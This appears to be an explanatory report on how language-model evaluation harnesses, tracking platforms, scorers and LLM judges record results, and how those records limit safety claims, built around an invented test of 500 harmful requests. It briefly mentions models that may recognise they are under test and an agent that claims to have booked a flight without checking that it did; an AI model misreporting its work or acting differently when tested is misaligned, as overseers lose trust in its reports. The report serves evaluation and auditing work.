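# What automated evaluation and experiment-tracking tools for language models record, and what safety claims the records support

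## Evaluation harnesses, tracking platforms and the claims that rest on them

An evaluation harness is software that gives a language model a set of test questions or tasks, scores the replies and writes the results to a file. A tracking platform stores many such results, with the settings and files used to produce them, so that people can compare them later. Most published figures about what a language model can do, or how often it does something harmful, come from a harness, and many then go into a tracking platform.

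People use these figures to rank models, to decide whether a model is fit for release, and to argue for or against regulation. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) draw on three years of maintaining a widely used harness and warn that conclusions about a model should be "informed by, not constituted by" its scores. The warning matters most for safety claims, which are statements about a model's risk in stated conditions, offered as reasons for a decision.

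### The path of one item

Each question or task in a test is called an item. ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, is a simple example of a test. Biderman and colleagues print the configuration file their harness uses to run it.

The item begins as a dataset entry with a question, usually four possible answers, and a key that marks the right one. The harness puts the question into a prompt template. In one common version of ARC, the template is the word "Question:", then the question, then "Answer:" on a new line. The model receives only that string, so the four options never appear together in its input.

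Next comes the model call. For this version of ARC the harness does not have the model write anything. A language model works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and a candidate answer *y* made of *m* tokens, the harness adds up

log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₀ | *x*) + log p(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀) + … + log p(*y*ₘ₋₁ | *x*, *y*₀, …, *y*ₘ₋₂)

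and does the same for the other candidates. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. If the totals are −3.2, −1.9, −5.0 and −4.4, the model has "chosen" the second option.

The scorer, the code or model that turns a reply into a score for one item, then compares the choice with the answer key and gives 1 or 0. After the last item, the harness averages the scores, usually adds a standard error, and writes an evaluation log with the settings, item records, scores and any errors. A run is one pass through the whole process, on one model with one set of settings.

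Safety tests mostly use a different method from ARC's because they are concerned with the text a model writes. Many commercial interfaces also withhold the probabilities that the ARC method needs. The harness lets the model generate a reply until it reaches a stopping condition, and a scorer then judges the text. Often the scorer is another call to a language model, known as an LLM judge. The documentation for *Inspect*, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, includes a small test of cybersecurity advice that uses an LLM judge. Unless the user names another judge, the model under test grades its own answers.

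### Harness, scaffold and platform

An agent scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let a model act over many steps instead of only answering a question. One Inspect example is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a hidden string on a computer. The scaffold gives the model a command line inside an isolated container, passes each command's output back to it, and allows up to three submissions. The scorer checks whether the string appears in the submitted answer. Inspect runs this whole loop where a plain test would call the model once, and it can run a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code there instead. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise it while the model stays the same.

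Writers use "harness" for both the software that runs an evaluation and the software around an agent's model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness (or scaffold)". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but notes that several products use "harness" for everything except the model. Below, "harness" alone means the evaluation harness, and "scaffold" means everything around an agent's model.

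"Task" is nearly as ambiguous. Anthropic uses it to mean a single item, but in Inspect and in the harness of Biderman and colleagues it means an entire test. A success rate "on 50 tasks" could therefore refer to 50 questions or 50 benchmarks. Items are also called "samples" or "instances". In this report, "transcript" means the full record of what a model saw, wrote and did on one item, which other sources call a trace, trajectory or rollout. A transcript can mislead about what the agent achieved. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the evaluator should check whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

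A tracking platform mainly keeps the history of runs, so that a team can see which settings produced which results and what changed over time. The big platforms have added evaluation functions of their own, but usually a harness produces the results and sends them to the platform. The platform can preserve only what it receives. If nobody saved the individual replies, they can't be recovered from the averages.

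### How the tools developed

The tracking platforms are older than the testing of chatbots. Weights & Biases, founded in 2017, and MLflow, which the software company Databricks released in 2018, helped engineers keep track of the many versions of a model they trained.

Harnesses for language models came after GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt. EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, wanted to compare its models with GPT-3's published results. Biderman and colleagues maintain the group's lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), whose repository dates to 28 August 2020 according to the software index ecosyste.ms. The release page for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) says that the tool covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, has been used in hundreds of papers, and is the backend for the Open LLM Leaderboard,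 a public ranking of models.

Stanford built HELM because developers were choosing their own tests, so their results hardly overlapped. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that models had been tested on average in only 17.9% of the 16 situations they considered central. They raised that to 96.0% by running 30 models themselves under common conditions, which took $38,001 in commercial fees and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. They also published every raw prompt and reply. HELM stopped growing on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which warns that tests may break as companies retire models and change their interfaces. The stored replies are therefore more valuable, because it may become impossible to rerun the test behind an old score.

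The UK institute released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. It comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. It also supports agents, tools and isolated containers, which makes it suitable for tests in which a model could do damage.

Agents also produce much longer records than multiple-choice tests, with a single attempt sometimes filling hundreds of pages where a multiple-choice item leaves a few numbers. In March 2025 the non-profit laboratory Transluce introduced Docent, which uses language models to summarise and search transcripts. That October the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explained that the institute had begun to study transcripts systematically because average pass rates on their own "can flatten important nuances". The institute worked with Meridian Labs to build a tool for this, *Inspect Scout*. It runs scanners,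 which are programs or models that search transcripts for a named behaviour such as refusal, and lets users test a scanner against examples that people have labelled. It reads transcripts from MLflow and Weights & Biases' Weave as well as from Inspect, so the same scanner can search records from both tracking platforms and an evaluation harness. The institute has since released another transcript tool, Transect.

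### Five hundred harmful requests

In an invented example that will recur, a company sends a model 500 harmful requests, once each. The scorer gives 1 to a reply that helps with the request and 0 to any other reply. The harness then prints a harm rate of 0.000 and a standard error of 0.000.

The second zero, the standard error, follows from the formula and does not show that the result is certain. A standard error estimates how much an average would move if one drew a fresh sample of items. The usual formula is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item scores and *n* is the number of items. When every score is 0, *s* is 0, so the standard error is 0 whether there are 5 requests or 500. Bootstrapping, which Biderman and colleagues describe as the default in lm-eval, also gives 0 here, because it draws new sets at random from the existing items and measures how the average varies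 among them. When all the existing scores are 0, every new set has an average of 0.

A model that declined every request would produce this harm rate. So would a wrong network address, if the scorer treats an empty reply as harmless. The scorer's code can also produce it in a subtler way. One of Inspect's tutorial scorers asks a judge model whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent and marks the item correct only if the judge's reply is exactly "yes". It marks the item incorrect if the judge replies "Yes, they are". This rule is cautious on a mathematics test, because any other reply counts against the model being tested. In a harm test where "yes" means harmful, the same rule would count any other reply as harmless.

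Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. A score of zero on a harm test is weaker evidence of a broken test, because a well-trained model may really refuse 500 blunt requests. But the team also has less incentive to look for a bug than it would after a zero on a coding test, because zero is the result it hoped for.

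Before concluding from the printed line that the model is safe, a reader would need answers to at least these questions:

1. Did all 500 requests reach the model, and did 500 replies come back?
2. What would the scorer have done with a harmful reply? Has anyone fed it one to find out?
3. Which version of the model did the company test, with what instructions and settings, and is that what it will release?
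4. How far from zero could the true rate be, for other requests of the same sort or for the same ones asked again?
5. What do the replies contain? A refusal, a misunderstanding and a botched attempt to help can all score 0.
6. Had the model met these requests in training, or could it tell that it was under test?
7. How hard did the testers push? Elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out what a model can do, may turn a refusal into an answer.
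8. Who will use the model, for what, and with access to which tools?
9. Can anyone outside the company check any of this?

### Three inferences

These questions fall along a chain of three inferences, and each link supports a stronger sentence than the one before.

The first step in the chain is from record to score. The record is a set of transcripts, which a reporting rule turns into the published number. The rule covers the whole procedure, including how failed attempts are treated. Suppose 100 of the 500 calls had failed and 2 of the remaining replies were harmful. The harm rate would be 0.4% of all 500 calls or 0.5% of the 400 replies. With no harmful replies, both rules give 0.000, and the published number doesn't show the 100 failures. If this step holds, the company may write that the model helped with none of these 500 requests, as this scorer judged them. Readers can settle this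 modest claim from the log if the harness saved enough data.

The claim "the model refuses harmful requests" describes a tendency, so supporting it requires a second step, from the score to the ability or tendency that the test is meant to measure. Textbooks use "construct validity" for whether a score reflects that ability or tendency. Below, "internal validity" is used for the same question, which is looser than its standard meaning of whether a study's design supports its causal conclusion. A score can be too low or too high. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The UK AI Security Institute notes that bugs and refusals in agent tests can produce failures that do not reflect what the agent is capable of. On a test of dangerous abilities, such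 a failure makes the model look safer than it is.

The last step, from what the test measured to behaviour in use, depends on external validity, and it has the thinnest published evidence. Biderman and colleagues doubt that many artificial benchmarks are informative about realistic deployment, and cite research in which safety-trained models looked less biased on the standard tests yet amplified biases in practical settings such as medicine. Broader testing helps only to a point. Liang and colleagues tried to cover as much as they could and to state the gap between what they aspired to evaluate and what they did evaluate, but their core tests were still only in English. The claim that a model is safe to release covers users who rephrase after a refusal, users who spread a request over ten innocent-looking messages, and agents that encounter a harmful instruction inside a web page, but five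 hundred requests, each sent once, test none of these cases.

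## What harnesses and tracking platforms record

Many of the nine questions about the 500 harmful requests are easy to answer while the test is running, because the harness has in memory which requests it sent, which model it called and what came back. Months later, a reader has only the files, and can answer those questions from them only if the harness saved these details and nobody has changed the files since.

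### The Inspect log

Inspect writes a log for every test it runs, including tests that fail or that the user interrupts. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the format, describes well over a hundred fields. They fall under these main headings:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error" |
| `eval` | The test's name, version and arguments; the dataset and its item identifiers; the model's name and settings; limits on messages, tokens, time and cost; versions of the test code and installed packages |
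| `plan` | The steps that lead from an item to a reply, such as a prompt template or an agent scaffold, with their parameters |
| `samples` | For each item: the input, the target answer, the conversation, the final output, the scores, a list of events, token use, times, any error, and any limit that stopped the attempt |
| `results` | How many items the run planned, completed and scored, with the averages and standard errors |
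| `stats` | Start and end times, and the tokens each model used |
| `error` | The message and technical trace of an error that halted the run |

For the 500 harmful requests, part of the log might look like this. All the values are invented, and most fields are missing.

```
"status": "success",
"eval": {
  "created": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "task": "harmful_requests",
  "dataset": {"name": "requests_v3", "samples": 500},
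  "model": "example/assistant-7",
  "config": {"epochs": 1, "fail_on_error": true},
  "revision": {"commit": "4e1c9ab", "dirty": true},
  "packages": {"inspect_ai": "0.3.287"}
},
"results": {
  "total_samples": 500,
  "completed_samples": 500,
  "scores": [{
    "name": "harm",
    "scored_samples": 500,
    "metrics": {"mean": {"value": 0.0},
                "stderr": {"value": 0.0}}
  }]
},
"stats": {"model_usage": {
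  "example/assistant-7": {"input_tokens": 31500,
                          "output_tokens": 14000},
  "example/judge-2":     {"input_tokens": 96000,
                          "output_tokens": 1000}
}}
```

These lines rule out some explanations for the zero. By default (`fail_on_error` set to true), Inspect fails the whole run at the first item that ends in an error, so a run with a wrong network address would not normally reach "success". The tested model wrote 14,000 tokens, or 28 per request, about the length of a short refusal. A total of 0 tokens would have meant that the scorer had passed 500 empty replies as harmless. The judge wrote two tokens per reply, enough for a one-word verdict but not for an explanation that someone could check.

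The entry `"dirty": true` means that the folder with the test code contained changes or new files that nobody had committed to version control, so a reader can't tell from the commit identifier exactly which code ran.

The `model` field holds only the name that the user requested, so it is limited evidence of which model replied. If a provider later puts a different model behind that name, new logs will have the same entry. A request can also pass to a fallback model, for instance after a refusal. Inspect lists these switches in the item's record. They matter a great deal in a test of refusals, because some of the replies would then come from a different model.

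An operator can also change settings during a run, for example by raising a token limit. Inspect stores the change separately from the launch settings, with its time and author. Someone who reads only the launch settings could get the limit wrong, so Inspect provides a function that combines them with the later changes.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect records the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus every call that ends in an error, unless the user asks for more. This saves storage and is enough to check that the right data was sent. For the other calls, the log contains the conversation in Inspect's own format rather than as the provider sent and received it. With most major providers, the log also keeps the provider's identifiers for individual requests, so a company can ask about a particular call. Users can turn off the detailed item records.

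Bugs in the harness can make a log wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several such bugs that the developers fixed in October 2026 alone:

- When one call to a provider triggered several billed requests, Inspect counted too few tokens.
- When an agent edited an earlier message, the logged copy of what the model had seen or written could change as well.
- Some damaged log files opened as if they were empty, with no error.
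- When a user ran several Hugging Face models or settings at once, Inspect could generate replies with the model and settings of the first request.

The last bug is the most worrying for a safety claim because it could attribute a score to a model that hadn't written the replies. The log includes package versions, so a reader can at least check whether a run came before a given fix.

### The files of lm-evaluation-harness and HELM

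EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness writes a results file containing the scores and standard errors, the configuration and version of each test, the number of items, the model's arguments and the random seeds. It writes a second file only if the user turns on the `log_samples` option. Each line of that file covers one item and contains the dataset entry, the prompt, the model's raw output, the answer that the harness extracted from it, and the score. If the company in the example had used this harness without the option, it would have an average of 0.000 and no replies to examine.

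HELM writes a folder for each run. One file specifies the run. Another contains every request with its reply, which HELM saves by default. Further files give the statistics for each item and for the whole test.

All three harnesses store enough for a reader to recompute an average, if the item records exist. They differ more in what they record when something goes wrong. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 repositories that compute scores for language models or use them in training, including all three harnesses. When a prompt is too long for the model, lm-evaluation-harness cuts off the beginning and issues a warning, but the results don't include a count of shortened prompts. On a long safety test, the missing part could be the system instructions. HELM skips missing results when it computes an average. A reader can work out how many it skipped from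 the full output, but not from the headline score.

### Changing a finished log

People sometimes have good reasons to change a log, such as a bug in the judge model or an item that a reviewer finds makes no sense. Inspect has functions for these corrections, and some of them can turn a bad result into a good one.

Suppose the model had helped with 5 of the 500 requests, a harm rate of 0.010. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two commands that would lower the printed rate to 0.000. The `exclude` command would remove those 5 items from the metrics, leaving 0 harmful replies out of 495. The `zero` command would keep the items but score them as empty attempts, giving 0 out of 500. To use it, the user first reruns the items with a program that does nothing, and Inspect then copies the resulting scores into the original log.

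`zero` worsens a model's result on a coding test, because an empty attempt normally fails, but improves it on a harm test, because doing nothing causes no harm.

Both commands recompute the metrics and overwrite the log file, but the item's history keeps the old score next to the new one, with an author and a reason. The transcript doesn't change, so anyone who opened the five items would still find the harmful replies. The author's name is less reliable because users can replace the default, which Inspect takes from their version-control identity or computer account.

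The trace varies among the other ways of changing a log:

- **Editing a score by hand.** The `edit_score` function keeps the earlier values and adds an event to the item's record. In the example that UK AISI gives, a reviewer changes a score to 0.95 because of a bug in the judge.
- **Invalidating items.** Inspect stores the time, author and reason, and marks the whole log as containing invalid items. The function that reverses this step doesn't ask for an author or a reason.
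- **Rescoring.** The `inspect score` command runs a scorer over the saved conversations without calling the tested model again. The user chooses whether the new scores join the old ones or replace them. A rescored file can carry "-scored" in its name.
- **Recovering a crashed run.** Inspect normally marks the unfinished items so that a later retry will run them. With another setting, it records that the operator stopped them, and the log can then end with the status "success".

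Recovering the log of a crashed run requires care in a harm test. Refusals tend to be short, so the replies still in progress at the crash may well include a disproportionate number of long, helpful ones. UK AISI warns that many unfinished items usually indicate a general failure, such as a provider outage. Users can set a maximum number of unfinished items, above which Inspect will not recover the log.

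This record-keeping is optional. The documentation also shows a simpler method, in which a user reads a log into memory, changes it and writes it back without recording an author or a reason. One of the two log formats is plain text, which a user can edit in any text editor. An edit history is therefore good evidence of the edits it contains, but an empty one shows only that nobody used the functions that keep a history. To detect other changes, a reader would need something outside the file, such as an earlier copy.

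### Tracking platforms

A log describes one run, but a company may test a model dozens of times during training, usually using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. MLflow and Weights & Biases store each run's data under its own identifier.

If a team logs the same measurement at every checkpoint, the platform can plot it as a curve. The harm rate on the 500 requests might fall from 0.310 at the first checkpoint to 0.000 at the twentieth. A comparison table puts the runs side by side, so the team can see, for example, that the system instructions changed between the twelfth and thirteenth runs. The platform can also store the dataset, the evaluation log and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

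Both platforms can also store traces, which are nested records of the operations behind a result, such as each model call, tool call and scoring step. Weights & Biases does this in Weave, which is separate from the part that keeps the run history.

The inspect_wandb add-on sends data from Inspect runs to both parts of Weights & Biases, the run history and Weave. The run history receives the system state, the code version, the command that started the test and any files the user has chosen. Weave receives a trace for each item, including the scaffold's steps, the model calls and the scoring. A shared run identifier connects the two. Once a user has installed the add-on and set up a project, it logs every Inspect run in that software environment without changes to the test code. A team can install the add-on without Weave, but it then logs no item-by-item traces.

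In June 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released *olmo-eval*, a harness that records this kind of history as part of the evaluation. It stores every run, its configuration and its results in a common structure, so that developers can group related experiments and compare checkpoints over time. Its viewer compares two checkpoints question by question, which can reveal changes that an average hides. For example, if two checkpoints each help with 10 of the 500 requests, their harm rates are both 0.020, but the second may refuse the ten that the first helped with and help with ten others. The tool also reports the smallest difference between scores that is reliably distinguishable from noise.

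Suppose the company shows a regulator its curve for twenty checkpoints. The history is good evidence that someone logged these results, roughly when, and under which settings. If another firm hosts the platform, the regulator doesn't have to rely entirely on the company for the dates. The history also helps guard against honest mistakes, such as comparing two checkpoints that were given different instructions.

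The record can't prove that the company logged every run. A researcher can run the test on a machine without the add-on or send the results to another project, and users of both MLflow and Weights & Biases can delete runs. The 0.000 might be the only result, but it would be much less impressive if it were the best of a dozen.

The history also can't show by itself that the tested model is the one people will use, because it only connects a score to a name or a file. If the company stored the weights and later publishes them, outsiders can compare the stored file with the published one. They can't do this if the company offers the model only through its own service, where it may also have added instructions, filters or tools that the test lacked.

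A long history of results does not make a bad test valid. A single scorer bug could produce twenty zeros in a row. A curve that starts at 0.310 and falls is more reassuring because the scorer has returned some nonzero scores. But the scorer may still have missed subtler harmful replies from later checkpoints.

### Traces and token counts

Platforms can exchange traces more easily if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes proposed names for calls to language models. The proposal still has the status "Development", so the names may change.

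OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. It has separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that replied, which would help when model names change. Recording the messages is optional, partly because they are likely to contain private information. A trace with only the recommended fields could therefore show the settings and lengths of 500 calls without including the text of any reply.

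Even the recorded prompt lengths depend on how the provider counts tokens. Many providers offer caching, which keeps the processed form of a long prompt so that the next call can reuse it. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, a user sends all of *Pride and Prejudice* with a question, then sends the same text again in a second call. For the second call, Anthropic reports 21 "input tokens" and counts the 188,086 tokens read from the cache separately.

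OpenTelemetry wants "input tokens" to include the cached ones. OpenTelemetry therefore gives a formula for converting Anthropic's numbers:

input tokens = Anthropic's input tokens + tokens read from the cache + tokens written to the cache

By this formula, the second call has 188,107 input tokens. Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, although one is almost 9,000 times the other.

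Masters and colleagues report a smaller difference. For one cached call to an Anthropic model, they found token counts of 260,421 and 130,213, a ratio of 2.0. They attribute the difference to the two conventions, with OpenTelemetry's count including the cached tokens and Anthropic's leaving them out. However, the larger count seems to include the cached tokens twice. The two counts differ by 130,208, which is only 5 less than the smaller count. If the call had 130,208 cached tokens and 5 others, the smaller count already includes the cached tokens, and Anthropic's own "input tokens" would have been 5. A tool would produce the larger count if it received a total that followed OpenTelemetry's rule and then added the cached tokens again. The numbers come from a bug report for Langfuse, another platform that stores traces, which fits this explanation.

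Cost records have similar problems. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many model providers, estimated a cost of $0.091 for usage that Anthropic billed at $0.054. They also compare two versions of a coding agent, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. When a task needs retries, SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt and mini-swe-agent counts only the last, so SWE-agent can report a cost 30% to 100% higher. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the cost fields in the company's toolkit for building agents are estimates, calculated on the user's computer from a built-in price list.

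A wrong token count can also stop an agent early and make it look less capable than it is. Evaluators often give an agent a token limit, and most agent scaffolds resend the whole conversation at each step, so cached tokens can make up most of the total. If the counter adds them twice, an agent with a limit of 2 million tokens may have to stop after little more than 1 million. Inspect lets the user choose which tokens count towards the limit and stores that choice in the log.

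According to UK AISI, Inspect double-counted some of the intermediate steps that OpenAI's reasoning models write before they answer. It therefore shortened the agent's conversation history too early, and the agent had to continue with less of its earlier work available. The developers fixed the error on 9 October 2026.

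## How replies are turned into scores

Two people can apply different scoring rules to the same complete log of replies and publish different numbers without either making a mistake. Their rules may differ in how they score single attempts, combine repeated attempts, or handle attempts that produced nothing.

### Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers

Adding up log probabilities, as in the ARC example, favours short answers, because a log probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total.

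Many harnesses therefore also offer a version that divides the total by the length of the answer. The two methods can disagree about the same item. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example question from MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects: "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell". Here it is with invented log probabilities:

| Option | Total log probability | Characters | Log probability per character |
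|---|---|---|---|
| via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | −11.1 | 37 | −0.30 |
| only in the presence of insulin | −12.4 | 31 | −0.40 |
| via hexokinase | −7.0 | 14 | −0.50 |
| via monocarbylic acid transporters | −17.0 | 34 | −0.50 |

By the total, the model chooses hexokinase and scores 0. Per character, it chooses GLUT4 and scores 1.

Averages per token also depend on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits the GLUT4 answer into 8 tokens and the hexokinase answer into 4, the averages are −1.39 and −1.75, so the GLUT4 answer scores higher. A second model might assign the same totals but split the hexokinase answer into 6 tokens. The hexokinase answer's average would then be −1.17, higher than the GLUT4 answer's.

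To avoid this dependence on the tokeniser, Biderman and colleagues provide a score in lm-eval that divides by the answer's length in bytes. According to *Beyond Metrics* (2024), the code counts characters instead. The two counts are the same for plain English, where each letter takes one byte, but differ for Chinese, where a character usually takes three.

Another option in lm-eval, which few evaluators use, subtracts the answer's log probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". This corrects for phrases to which the model assigns high probability in any context.

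The same problem affects perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common ways of computing it for Llama-2-7B on the same text. Dividing the total log probability by the number of tokens gave a perplexity of 5.47, and dividing it by the number of words gave 8.79.

### The LLaMA-65B discrepancy

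In 2023 Meta reported that LLaMA-65B, the largest of its new language models, scored 63.7% on MMLU. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed the same model at 48.8%. Users wondered which number was wrong, and Hugging Face investigated.

Meta had adapted code from MMLU's creators at the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley code gives the model the question and the four options, then compares the probabilities of only A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable of these letters counts as the answer, even if some other token is more probable.

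HELM lets the model write its answer and checks whether that answer is the correct letter. In Hugging Face's example, the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of the four letters. HELM therefore marks the item wrong, although the Berkeley code marks it correct.

The version of lm-eval used for the leaderboard compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It therefore also measured how likely the model was to produce the wording of each option.

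Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B ranks first under the Berkeley code and HELM, but Falcon-40B ranks above it under lm-eval. GPT-NeoX-20B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, except when lm-eval scores it on whole answers.

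The prompts also differed slightly (lm-eval, for example, left out a line naming the subject), so the table can't show how much of the gap came from the scoring rule alone. Biderman and colleagues later isolated the rule's effect by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the strings whose probabilities lm-eval compared. Switching from whole answers to letters raised Mistral-7B's score from 48.3% to 58.6% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 29.1% to 25.4%. Perhaps the weaker model could identify some correct answers from their text but hadn't learned to match them to letters.

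The developers of lm-eval changed its MMLU code to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable but didn't establish 63.7% as the true score, because restricting the model to four letters helps it by ruling out every other reply. Chatbot users don't restrict replies this way.

### Extracting an answer from text

When a model replies in free text, the scorer has to find the answer in the reply. Usually the prompt asks for a fixed format, and the scorer uses a regular expression (a search pattern) to extract the answer. The scorer then compares the extracted answer with the answer key.

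If the pattern for the glucose question requires "Answer:" followed by a letter, it doesn't match "The GLUT4 transporters carry it, so A is right," and the reply is marked wrong even though the answer is correct. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the replies, readers can't tell whether a model got the answers wrong or only failed to follow the format. A pattern that developers wrote while looking at one model's replies can also favour models that write similarly.

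Scorers differ in how they handle text they can't parse. Masters and colleagues found two rules in simple-evals, a set of tests from OpenAI. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a reply without a recognisable answer is marked wrong. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a judge model, and if the code can't read the judge's verdict, it records the question as "not attempted". One of the reported scores covers only attempted questions, so it excludes these.

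Searching for fixed phrases is an especially poor way to detect harmful replies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. It also missed most of the softer refusals. A company that used such a detector could measure a harm rate near zero for a model that often helps with harmful requests.

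### Running tests and checking the final state

For some tasks, the scorer can check the model's output without interpreting its words. In HumanEval, a model completes short Python functions, and the scorer runs each function against a set of tests. SWE-bench gives an agent a software project and a description of a real bug. The agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the scorer applies it and runs the project's tests.

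This accepts any solution that works, however the model wrote it. It also accepts a wrong solution if the tests don't cover the mistake.

τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks that require changes to a database. One kind of scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Another compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. If an agent looks up an order twice before it cancels it, the database is correct but the calls don't match the list.

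Masters and colleagues applied both kinds of scorer to the same saved attempts. The choice of scorer changed scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the final state is the better test for a company that only wants the order cancelled, but it would miss an agent that sent a customer's address to a stranger and left the database correct. Similarly, a scorer that checks only the final message would miss a forbidden tool call.

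### LLM judges

A judge model receives a prompt with the request, the reply and the criteria. It writes a verdict, and ordinary code turns the verdict into a number. The criteria can specify in advance how to score difficult cases. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a judge model to assess whether answers are harmless, with instructions in the prompt to count incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. This rule makes sense for measuring whether the text could hurt anyone, but it also gives a perfect safety score to a broken model that writes only gibberish.

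Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when one verdict is rare. Suppose people read the 500 replies in the running example and find 10 harmful ones, while the judge labels all 500 harmless. The judge matches people's verdicts on 490 replies, or 98%, but misses every harmful one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

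Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. In the example, a rater who always answers "harmless" would match people 98% of the time, so *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.98 and kappa is 0.

#### Agreement with people

On narrow tasks with clear criteria, judges agree with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three judges decided whether two records described the same thing. Their kappas against the people's agreed labels were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.87, while two people had a kappa of 0.90 with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI replies, the judge had a kappa of 0.71 with people, who had 0.76 among themselves.

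Some results for harmful replies are just as good. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reached 0.86 on whether a model had complied unsafely, although this figure is based on one person's labels for 185 replies. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, the majority vote of three judges matched people's labels about 94% of the time.

Difficult replies lower these numbers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports on 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Two people labelled the replies, settled their differences, and found 108 ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, did so 102 times (about 77%). These rates don't apply to ordinary replies, because the sample was harder, but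 companies most need a reliable judge for borderline replies.

Judges agree much less with people about which of two answers is better. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judge configurations with votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, and found kappas from 0.08 to 0.17. The judges may account for little of this disagreement, since the researchers reached a kappa of only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 comparisons themselves. A low kappa is weak evidence of a poor judge when people disagree this much.

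In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of comparisons and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with expert preferences, the judge with the highest kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, matched people 84.9% of the time but scored 0.511 on kappa. For all 21 judges, kappa on a 100-point scale was 34 to 41 points lower than the percentage of matches.

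Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511 to chance agreement, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to produce the whole gap. They describe MT-Bench's three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as balanced, which would make chance agreement about 33%. Their percentage also leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. If kappa includes those ties, raw agreement on all comparisons would be about 67%, and leaving ties out of the percentage would explain most of the gap. Either way, the 85% figure makes this judge look better than it is.

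#### Known biases

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should prefer the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5. Those last two scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, which measures whether a judge repeats its verdicts, so rerunning them would have made them look trustworthy.

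A harm judge usually scores one reply at a time, so the order of replies can't bias its judgment. It can still repeat other mistakes just as consistently.

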